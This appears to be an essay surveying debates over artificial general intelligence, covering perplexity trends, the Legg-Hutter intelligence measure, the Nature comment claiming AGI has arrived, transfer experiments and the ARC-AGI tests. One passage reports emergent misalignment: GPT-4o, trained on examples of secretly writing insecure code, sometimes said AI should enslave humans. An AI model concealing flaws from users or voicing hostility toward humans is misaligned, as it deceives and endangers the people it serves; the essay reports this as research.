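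Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI has published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

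So prediction is improving quickly, at least for code. Whether general ability must improve with it is less clear, because perplexity is an average. Most tokens are easy, and a model can lower its average by predicting commas and common phrases slightly better while still failing at the rare token that depends on a long chain of reasoning. Only near-perfect prediction would require a model to master everything that people write about, and nobody knows how close to perfect it would have to be. The argument makes it plausible that general ability could grow out of prediction, but researchers must test the models and look inside them for the equivalent of Beth's map to find out whether it has.

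### A measure of intelligence that comes in degrees

Measuring degrees of intelligence requires a scale, and the best-known formal one comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards, and an environment is whatever sends them. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

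The formal measure adds up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × expected reward

The expected reward is the average total that the agent collects in an environment, and by definition this total cannot exceed 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The environments cannot all count equally because there are infinitely many of them, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that giving more weight to the simpler ones encourages agents to prefer simple explanations.

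Suppose there were only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 10. Their weights would be 1/8, or 0.125, and 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

| Agent | Reward in the 3-bit environment | Reward in the 10-bit environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the 10-bit environment | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.076 |
| Specialist in the 3-bit environment | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |

The generalist is mediocre in both environments, but it scores 77 times as much as the specialist for the harder one. It scores less than the specialist for the easier one. Breadth raises the score on this measure only because there are so many environments to be good at, and the simplest ones carry a lot of weight. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) mentions this very high weight on the simplest problems as a possible criticism.

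Deep Blue has a little intelligence on such a scale, and Kasparov has more. Legg and Hutter note that he could cope with a change to the rules of chess. But the existence of a scale does not show that small improvements can lead from the bottom to the top.

The measure also has a technical problem, because nobody can compute K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those may run for ever without giving any sign of it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* therefore calls the measure unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing K with a computable quantity, possibly Leonid Levin's version, which also accounts for how long a program runs.

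K also depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer on which the programs run. One machine might have a short command for the 10-bit environment and need a longer program for the other environment, which would swap their complexities. The specialist in the first row would then score 0.125 and beat the generalist, though neither agent had changed. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) relays a suggestion from Legg and Hutter to choose the machine by a definite rule, such as taking the universal machine with the fewest internal states. That would make the scores definite, but it is hard to see what the number of states has to do with intelligence.

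Another objection is to the very idea of a general learner. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. Suppose a learner sees three bits and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four bits. Whatever the first three are, one sequence continues with 0 and one with 1, so every rule, including one that always bets against the pattern, is right in exactly 8 of the 16 cases.

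No learner can therefore be best at all problems. A reader who joined Aaronson's debate with Pinker took this as support for the view that human intelligence is specialised for life in small groups that pick berries and avoid predators. But the problems that people and machines face are not a fair sample of all possible ones. Patterns in this world tend to continue, so a learner that expects them to will beat one that doesn't across a huge range of tasks. Legg and Hutter's weights build in the same expectation. The theorem applies to brains as much as to programs, and brains still became as general as they are.

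### The claim that it has already happened

Some researchers think the debate about paths to general intelligence is out of date because machines have already reached it. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares current models to the ENIAC of 1945, which was slow and unreliable but still the first general-purpose electronic computer. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, makes the fullest case so far. Two of the four are philosophers.

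Chen and colleagues start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Their main argument, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that we infer other people's understanding from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They think the same standard should apply to machines.

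Erika Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. Another group at the same university found in 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle tier is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the lower two tiers, and that no one asks more of a person.

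Much of the comment answers objections. Models do not set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which people consulted only for answers. They have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. They state falsehoods with confidence, as people with false memories do. They need far more examples than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. Some object that they lack a model of the world, but Chen and colleagues say that having one requires only the ability to tell what would happen if circumstances were different.

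On Daily Nous, philosophers who discussed the comment found some of these answers too quick. Will Conner suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, which the oracle example does not refute. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric to count tasks that need a body. Chen and colleagues could reply that bodily skills are not cognitive, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that grasping with five fingers and picking out objects in a cluttered room take a lot of intelligence, even though people do both effortlessly.

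The chess-master answer works only for someone who already thinks of intelligence as performance. Legg and Hutter, for example, say that dealing with a hard problem immediately shows experience rather than intelligence. They take intelligence to be adapting and learning as quickly as the problem allows, so on their view the player who needed one year is probably the more intelligent. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* would judge machines against a human with the same energy and space, and compares the present practice to claiming to have achieved flight by firing a projectile from a huge cannon.

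### Behaviour and what produces it

*Nature* printed replies, including a letter called "Statistical approximation is not general intelligence". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer version of it in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where they argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs of people. The birds could do this even with photographs they had never seen, which does not imply that they could reason abstractly. More recently, researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, the models tended to give a confident judgement while people tended to withhold a firm one.

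The news study is good evidence, but Chen and colleagues could accept it, since overconfidence is a behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard is weaker. That definition counts only the rewards an agent earns, not how it works, so they cannot use it to require a particular inner process. They can use it to argue, as they also do, that the models fail in too many environments. Part of that argument has become less convincing. They discount the models' mathematical proofs partly because some of the problems Paul Erdős left were open only through neglect, but neglect cannot explain the Navier–Stokes proof.

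In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation of what people do. We do have an alternative for language models, because engineers built them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation, and he thinks this explains their behaviour without appealing to understanding. He says that establishing general intelligence in a machine would require showing that its known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

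No machine could pass that test, because a program's mechanism accounts for whatever it does. Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but his condition would exclude it. By the same reasoning, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. He also overestimates how much the known mechanism explains. Researchers can state how training adjusts a model's weights, but that does not explain how the trained model solves a particular equation. Leon Bergen, one of the four behind the comment, told Johnson, "we do not understand why we were successful".

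The philosopher Ned Block has an older and better objection. Imagine a look-up table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply to each. It would pass any test conducted by keyboard within that length, but few people would call it intelligent. Any intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the replies. Good output can therefore only be evidence of intelligence.

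Such a table could never exist. Messages of only 100 characters, using 26 letters and the space, allow about 10^143 possibilities, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin correctly replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the table settles a question about concepts. He then cites language models as evidence that an unintelligent system with good output can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. A model gives sensible replies to messages that nobody has sent before and is far too small to contain the table, so it must use a more compact method, which the thought experiment does not identify.

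His remarks on evidence are more useful. A shopper can normally tell fruit at a glance, but not in a shop she knows stocks very good imitations. In the same way, fluent conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a program that engineers built to produce it than in a person. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly calls it circular to build a system with a test in mind and then evaluate it by that test. This objection applies especially to Turing-test results. It is weaker for tasks that developers did not prepare a model for, or where a convincing imitation would not help, such as finding a valid proof.

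### Moving the standard

Defenders of AI have long complained that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. People regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of intellect until computers achieved it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a quip attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, sees the same pattern in the study of animals. When New Caledonian crows bent wire into hooks to get food, sceptics explained this kind of behaviour as instinct, then as conditioning, and then as a special-purpose adaptation.

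Gilestro asks sceptics to say what would change their minds. They should name a test that somebody could run and that would also count as evidence for a human or an animal, and they should settle on it before the results come in. This is a fair demand, and not every critic meets it. When a reader asked Maudlin whether a system's performance alone could ever persuade him, he answered "No, of course not". He would consider evidence about how the system works, but he wants its workings to resemble ours in the appropriate way, and he says nobody yet understands how ours work.

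Critics have two good answers. One is that a passed test sometimes turns out to have been a bad test. A Mind Matters article on Chollet's ideas (2025) says that Kasparov had to use general intelligence to acquire his skill at chess, whereas a team at IBM engineered Deep Blue's. Before 1997 it was reasonable to guess that only a general mind could play at that level, and Deep Blue showed that the guess was wrong. Gilestro accepts that one such revision can be justified, but objects to revising the standard every time a program meets it.

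The other answer is that the optimists have also moved the standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and that some people now use it for high benchmark scores or for the ability to do a large share of paid work. They have a point, and the profit threshold in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is an example of this shift.

### One scale or many

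Pinker rejects an assumption shared by the people who expect progress by degrees and many of their critics, that general intelligence is one thing a system can have more or less of. In a 2022 exchange that Aaronson published, Pinker defends IQ as a measure of differences between people but calls it irrelevant to AI. He compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a powerful engine may well have a good sound system too, and the rating reflects that, but nobody can learn from it how engines work. He thinks "superintelligence", like "superpower", is a word for abilities that people have combined in their imagination and that no single mechanism could supply.

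Aaronson replies that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said this about the computer, asking why anyone would expect one device to play music, send messages, keep accounts and simulate physics. Those tasks do have a common basis, because a machine can do all of them by manipulating symbols. Pinker therefore can't dismiss the idea by pointing to the variety of the tasks, but the example doesn't show whether the abilities that make up general intelligence also have a common basis.

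Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists and comes in degrees, but they deny that those degrees fall on a single scale. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. Legg and Hutter's dependence on a reference machine illustrates this well, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not use that example. Google DeepMind researchers partly conceded the same point in 2023. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, they graded systems by level of performance but kept narrow and general ones separate.

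Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", meaning that it combines superhuman skill in some areas with failures that few humans would show, sometimes in the same area. They discuss image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to image features that people cannot perceive, which counts against critics who take the errors as proof that the programs never learned the concepts. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so a bizarre mistake does not show that a system is unintelligent. Equally, a system with a high IQ score may lack the other abilities that people with such scores usually have.

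If they are right, it makes little sense to ask how close a program is to human-level intelligence. There would be no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence, which counts against a difference in kind, but there would also be no single path from one to the other. A program might become extremely capable without ever resembling a person. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short response to the *Nature* comment, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. Goldfeder (2026) goes further and argues that human intelligence is itself specialised.

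Alexander defends the ordinary concept of intelligence by comparing it to strength, which is also a bundle of different abilities. Nobody can say whether Mike Tyson or Arnold Schwarzenegger is stronger overall, but Tyson is certainly stronger than Alexander's grandmother. Both words are useful because the abilities they cover correlate. Grip strength in one hand correlates with grip strength in the other at 0.76, and scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72. Alexander adds that the pattern extends beyond people, since GPT-4 does better than GPT-2 on both parts of the test.

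Mitchell disagrees about machines, writing in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. She and Alexander can both be right, because they are comparing different things. Alexander compares one model with another, and newer models have tended to be better at nearly everything. Mitchell asks how well one success predicts a model's other abilities. A person who can draft a sound contract can almost certainly count its clauses, but someone has to check whether a language model that drafts one can do the same.

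## Experiments on whether one skill carries over to others

Developers usually train each new model on more of everything, so broad improvement from one model to the next does not show that learning one skill improves others. A transfer experiment isolates the effect of training on one task. Researchers take two copies of the same program, train one on task A, and test both on task B. The training has transferred if the trained copy does better on B, and the transfer is negative if it does worse.

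These experiments matter to the dispute because a program whose skills don't help it learn new ones needs fresh training for every new task, however many it has already learned. Transfer is easily confused with two other achievements. An algorithm can master many tasks by learning each from scratch, and a single network can hold hundreds of skills that never help one another.

### From Go to chess and Atari

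DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. The program uses these to search possible continuations and choose a move. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its predictions get closer to the actual results of the games.

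AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses.

But Silver and colleagues reused only the algorithm across games, training a separate AlphaZero network for each one from random weights. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. A strong chess player who takes up shogi has a head start on a novice, but AlphaZero's shogi network started with nothing learned from chess.

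AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game to search through possible moves. MuZero, the subject of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns to predict the consequences of moves. It outperformed earlier systems on Atari video games and matched AlphaZero's superhuman level at the board games, though it too learned each game separately. DeepMind later combined AlphaZero's algorithm with a language model in AlphaProof, which proves theorems. The algorithm can be applied to many kinds of problems, but each game-playing network it produces is about as narrow as Deep Blue.

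### Gato and GPT-3

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network of about 1.2 billion weights. The researchers converted text, images, button presses and robot-arm movements into tokens, and trained Gato to predict the text and the actions. Most of the actions came from recordings of specialist programs. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's level, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks.

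Gato's many skills did not make it especially good at any of them. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari beat human scores on 44. On the hardest level of a game about following instructions, Gato scored 75%, while two programs trained only on that level scored 77% and 90%. Each specialist used its whole network for one kind of task, so some skills may have carried over in Gato without making up for the disadvantage of sharing a network. Still, these scores give no evidence that learning to stack blocks helped Gato play Atari.

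RoboCat, Gato's successor for robot arms, trained on 240 tasks together and then on 13 more. *RoboCat* (2023) reports that each new task on real robots took between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations. RoboCat could then generate more practice data for itself. A few hundred demonstrations is not many for a robot, but RoboCat still needed retraining to learn new tasks.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate a word after a few examples in its prompt, although it had been trained only to predict text. This few-shot learning looks much more like transfer, but the training text contained plenty of French alongside its English translation. The examples may therefore have triggered a skill GPT-3 had already practised instead of teaching it a new one.

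Later models usually need only an instruction. After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers can restrict this later stage to one subject and measure how performance in other subjects changes.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems by two methods. With reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that reached the right answer more likely. With supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce worked answers, in this case from a larger model. These were the average scores:

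| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | Other tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After worked answers | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning and training on worked answers both improved the model's mathematics, but training on worked answers badly damaged its performance on ordinary tasks. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 20 published models. They think reinforcement learning changes a model less because it works on answers the model already produces, and their measurements of the model's outputs support this. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also found that performance on other mathematics tests improved with the reinforcement learning stage but not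 with imitation.

The gain in other reasoning is smaller than it looks, because much of it comes from one planning benchmark, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same base model scored 54.3 on that benchmark before any mathematics training, so the score of 10.7 probably reflects answers in the wrong form more than an inability to plan. Without this benchmark, the average gain in other reasoning falls from 21 points to about 10 for reinforcement learning, and from 15 to 1 for training on worked answers.

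The problem affects Huan and colleagues' "transferability index" even more. The index divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain on mathematics. A rise from 10.7 to 65.4 is a relative gain of 511%, while the science benchmark's rise from 42.6 to 57.7 is a relative gain of 35%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also repeated the training with Huan's mathematics problems on both Qwen and Google's Gemma. With reinforcement learning, Qwen improved at code (from 29.4 to 35.3) and science (42.4 to 47.3) but got worse at using software tools (30.9 to 22.7) and following instructions (66.2 to 59.6). Gemma got slightly worse at science and better at using tools. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model lose skills too, and the same training can improve a skill in one model and weaken it in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports an extreme case,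 in which mathematics training raised a model's puzzle score from 9 to 21 but cut its code score from 67 to 30.

### Which skills gain from which training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects and tested each copy on all four. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over the course of training:

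| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Logic training helped with mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training did little for logic. If training improved one reasoning skill that both subjects shared, mathematics training should have helped with logic too. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that pretraining had included a lot of mathematics, and that almost any further training brought out what the model had learned from it.

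The science test is multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing would score 25%, but the model started at about 10%. Mathematics training raised its score to just under 20%, still worse than guessing. The model was probably learning to finish its answers in a form that the marking program could read.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tried to rule out that explanation by also using a larger model and by training until scores levelled off. The same asymmetry appeared across six subjects. Mathematics, code and science, all common in pretraining, improved with training on other subjects, while logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output mostly needed training of their own. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also cite work in which random or deliberately wrong rewards raised a model's mathematics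 scores, though these rewards are very unlikely to have taught it any mathematics.

Training on games can also improve reasoning. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of one model on 100 text-based games, on mathematics and on code, then tested them on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds. The untrained model got 56.0% right, the code-trained copy 59.0%, the mathematics-trained copy 62.3% and the game-trained copy 63.5%. Unlike AlphaZero's networks, the game-trained copy improved on problems outside its games. However, its lead over the mathematics-trained copy was small, and tests on competition mathematics and software repair were inconclusive.

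Part of what carries over between skills may be a way of learning. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model practised solving mathematics problems over several turns with hints from a teacher. Its first attempts at programming problems were no better afterwards, but it made better use of feedback. If general intelligence is defined as skill at learning, this small result is stronger evidence of it than a higher score on another test would be.

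The source of the training answers can also make these experiments hard to interpret. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes small models that improved at mathematics while training only on code or science questions, because a stronger teacher model corrected them and its corrections conveyed its mathematical ability. Such an experiment may measure the breadth of the teacher's abilities more than the effect of the training subject.

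### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but varying a good deal from question to question.

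Training GPT-4o on code changed its answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which counts against the idea that a language model handles each task separately. But the training didn't make the model able to do anything new. GPT-4o could already write hostile text, having read plenty of it, and the training made it do so more often. To show that a skill carries over to other tasks, an experiment needs tasks that the model failed before training and can't pass just by changing its manner.

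### What the model may already have known

A well-run transfer experiment shows that training a model on task A caused a change in its performance on task B, which a ranking of finished models cannot show. It doesn't show that the model learned the skill from A. If the pretraining text already contained examples of B, training on A may only have made the model more likely to use a skill it already had.

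One way to check whether training adds new ability is to let the untrained model try each problem many times. Cheng, Huang and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts. On a 2024 mathematics competition, mathematics training raised Qwen's success at the first attempt from 16% to 33%. But within 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%. This suggests that training only made good answers come sooner. On a planning task that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

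The competition result is weak evidence, though. The gap is only two problems out of 30. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The planning result is harder to explain as just an improvement in existing skills, but even there the training may have made rare successes more common without adding a new method.

A cleaner solution is to control the pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic story problems, so they knew everything in the training data. Two problems could have the same arithmetic but different settings, such as a zoo and a school. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 steps in setting A but only the simplest, two-step problems in setting B. Reinforcement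 learning then used both settings equally.

When setting B made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to produce the skill there, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems were in that setting. When the share was 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-step problems in setting B. Long chains of reasoning therefore carried over from one setting to the other, but only when the model already had some grasp of the new setting, which supports both sides a little. The models were tiny, however, and larger ones may need less pretraining on the new setting.

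Another approach is to choose a task A that shares no words with task B. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on meaningless sequences, such as balanced brackets or lists to sort, before any ordinary text. With the best of these sequences, a model needed only 55% of the usual amount of English text to predict English equally well. In smaller tests, training on brackets raised accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10% to 98%. Such gains disappeared when the researchers shuffled the training sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed their order, so the models must have learned something from the structure.

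Researchers disagree about how much a language model gains from a warm-up on artificial data before it trains on real text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, found that a warm-up on artificial languages cut the training text a model needed by a third. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, found that a warm-up on 164 million tokens of abstract patterns helped more than one on 1.6 billion tokens of good English. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that the warm-up in Hu and colleagues' largest experiment reduced prediction error by only about 0.6%. It also reports that models gradually lose what they learned in the warm-up once they start training on real text, and that repeating ordinary text helps more than the warm-up does.

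These experiments show that a statistical program can apply something it learned on one task to a very different one. They used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers seldom disclose what the pretraining data contain. To test whether a commercial model can go beyond its training, outsiders therefore have to give it problems that nobody has written down before, as the makers of ARC-AGI try to do.

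## Tests on problems the program has never met

A program can pass a test because it was trained on similar problems or because it can solve new ones. Some test designers try to measure only the second ability by writing problems they hope are not in the program's training data. The results are evidence about general intelligence but not about mind uploading.

### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

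As Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), developers can give a program skill at almost any task they know about in advance without making it better at anything else. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or add training data. Chollet imagines a program that only stores situations, each with a suitable response. When it meets a new situation, it copies the response from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, this program could master any video game without learning anything useful outside that game.

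The program OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It had learned only a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills across a range of tasks, so his definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the test was from the practice. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 5 million. They would score equally on a test of the game, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. A high score on a familiar task can't show this kind of intelligence, because the score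 doesn't reflect how much knowledge and practice went into achieving it.

The test problems have to be new to the developers as well as to the program. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Chollet objects that in such cases the developer has already solved the problems in abstract form and written the solution into the program, so the test measures the developer's ability rather than the program's.

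### Grid puzzles

Chollet's own test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured squares. Each puzzle shows about three input grids with their correct outputs. The solver must then draw the whole output for a new input, with every square correct. The puzzles use no words and assume only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist, that small numbers of things can be counted, and that shapes can be inside or outside one another.

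In one puzzle, the inputs contain a red object and a blue one separated by a gap. In the outputs, the red object has moved until it touches the blue one. That rule is obvious to most people, but other rules could fit the same examples. If the red object moved four squares in every example, "move red four squares" would also fit, but it would fail on a test input with a gap of five. The solver has to guess the designer's rule from very little evidence.

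Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. Chollet reported in December 2024 that GPT-3 had scored about 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, although models had grown enormously in between. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. It was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026.

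Critics of scaling were right that bigger models alone would not solve ARC-AGI-1, at least at the sizes developers have tried. But any who expected the puzzles to need a different kind of machine were wrong. Like GPT-4o, o3 computes its answers from learned weights, and it did better because of a further stage of training and more computation per answer.

It is less clear how much the scores show about general intelligence. The program that won a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. It could do nothing else, yet its score was four times what GPT-4o later achieved. Reasoning models may also have practised on similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 was once given a puzzle as rows of digits, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, it called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code. The ARC Prize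 Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, concludes that the model's training included plenty of ARC data. It suspects that leading models have trained, deliberately or accidentally, on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones are no longer very new to them.

A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. People need about 300 seconds to solve a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the original ones. The best competition entry that year, which had to run offline on limited hardware, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which used an open model and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of the model write and test small programs that turn the inputs into the outputs, and another step then checks and revises their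 answers. Frieder credits the score to many separate design choices, most of them made by people.

Another entry from 2026, a model trained from scratch with only 76 million weights, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 and beat the previous year's winner. It had about a thousandth as many weights as Kriuk's example. A model that small is very unlikely to be a general intelligence, so a program can evidently get fairly good at grid puzzles by specialising in them.

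### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games, 110 of them hidden from the public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning, then use this knowledge on later levels.

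One of the games, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and patrols. A new player doesn't know that it is a maze, or which coloured squares are guards. She has to work out how to move, then how combat works, then how the patrols move.

These games require abduction, since the player has to come up with rules that would explain what happens on the screen. Larson said that no known algorithm can perform abduction in general. The games also partly resemble Roitblat's ill-structured problems, because finding the goal is part of the task. Once found, though, the goal is definite, unlike the goal of protecting Venice.

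Completing a level is not enough for full marks. The score depends on the number of actions the program took compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / program's actions)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a program that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A program that takes fewer actions than the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, but no more than 100% for the whole game. Later levels have more weight, so a program that matches the baseline on the first level of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores about 7% for the game. Only actions in the game count, so the program can compute for any length of time between them.

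### What the human baseline means

The baseline comes from tests on members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the technical paper reports 486. Each person played several games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt at each game, and received about $130 plus $5 for every game completed.

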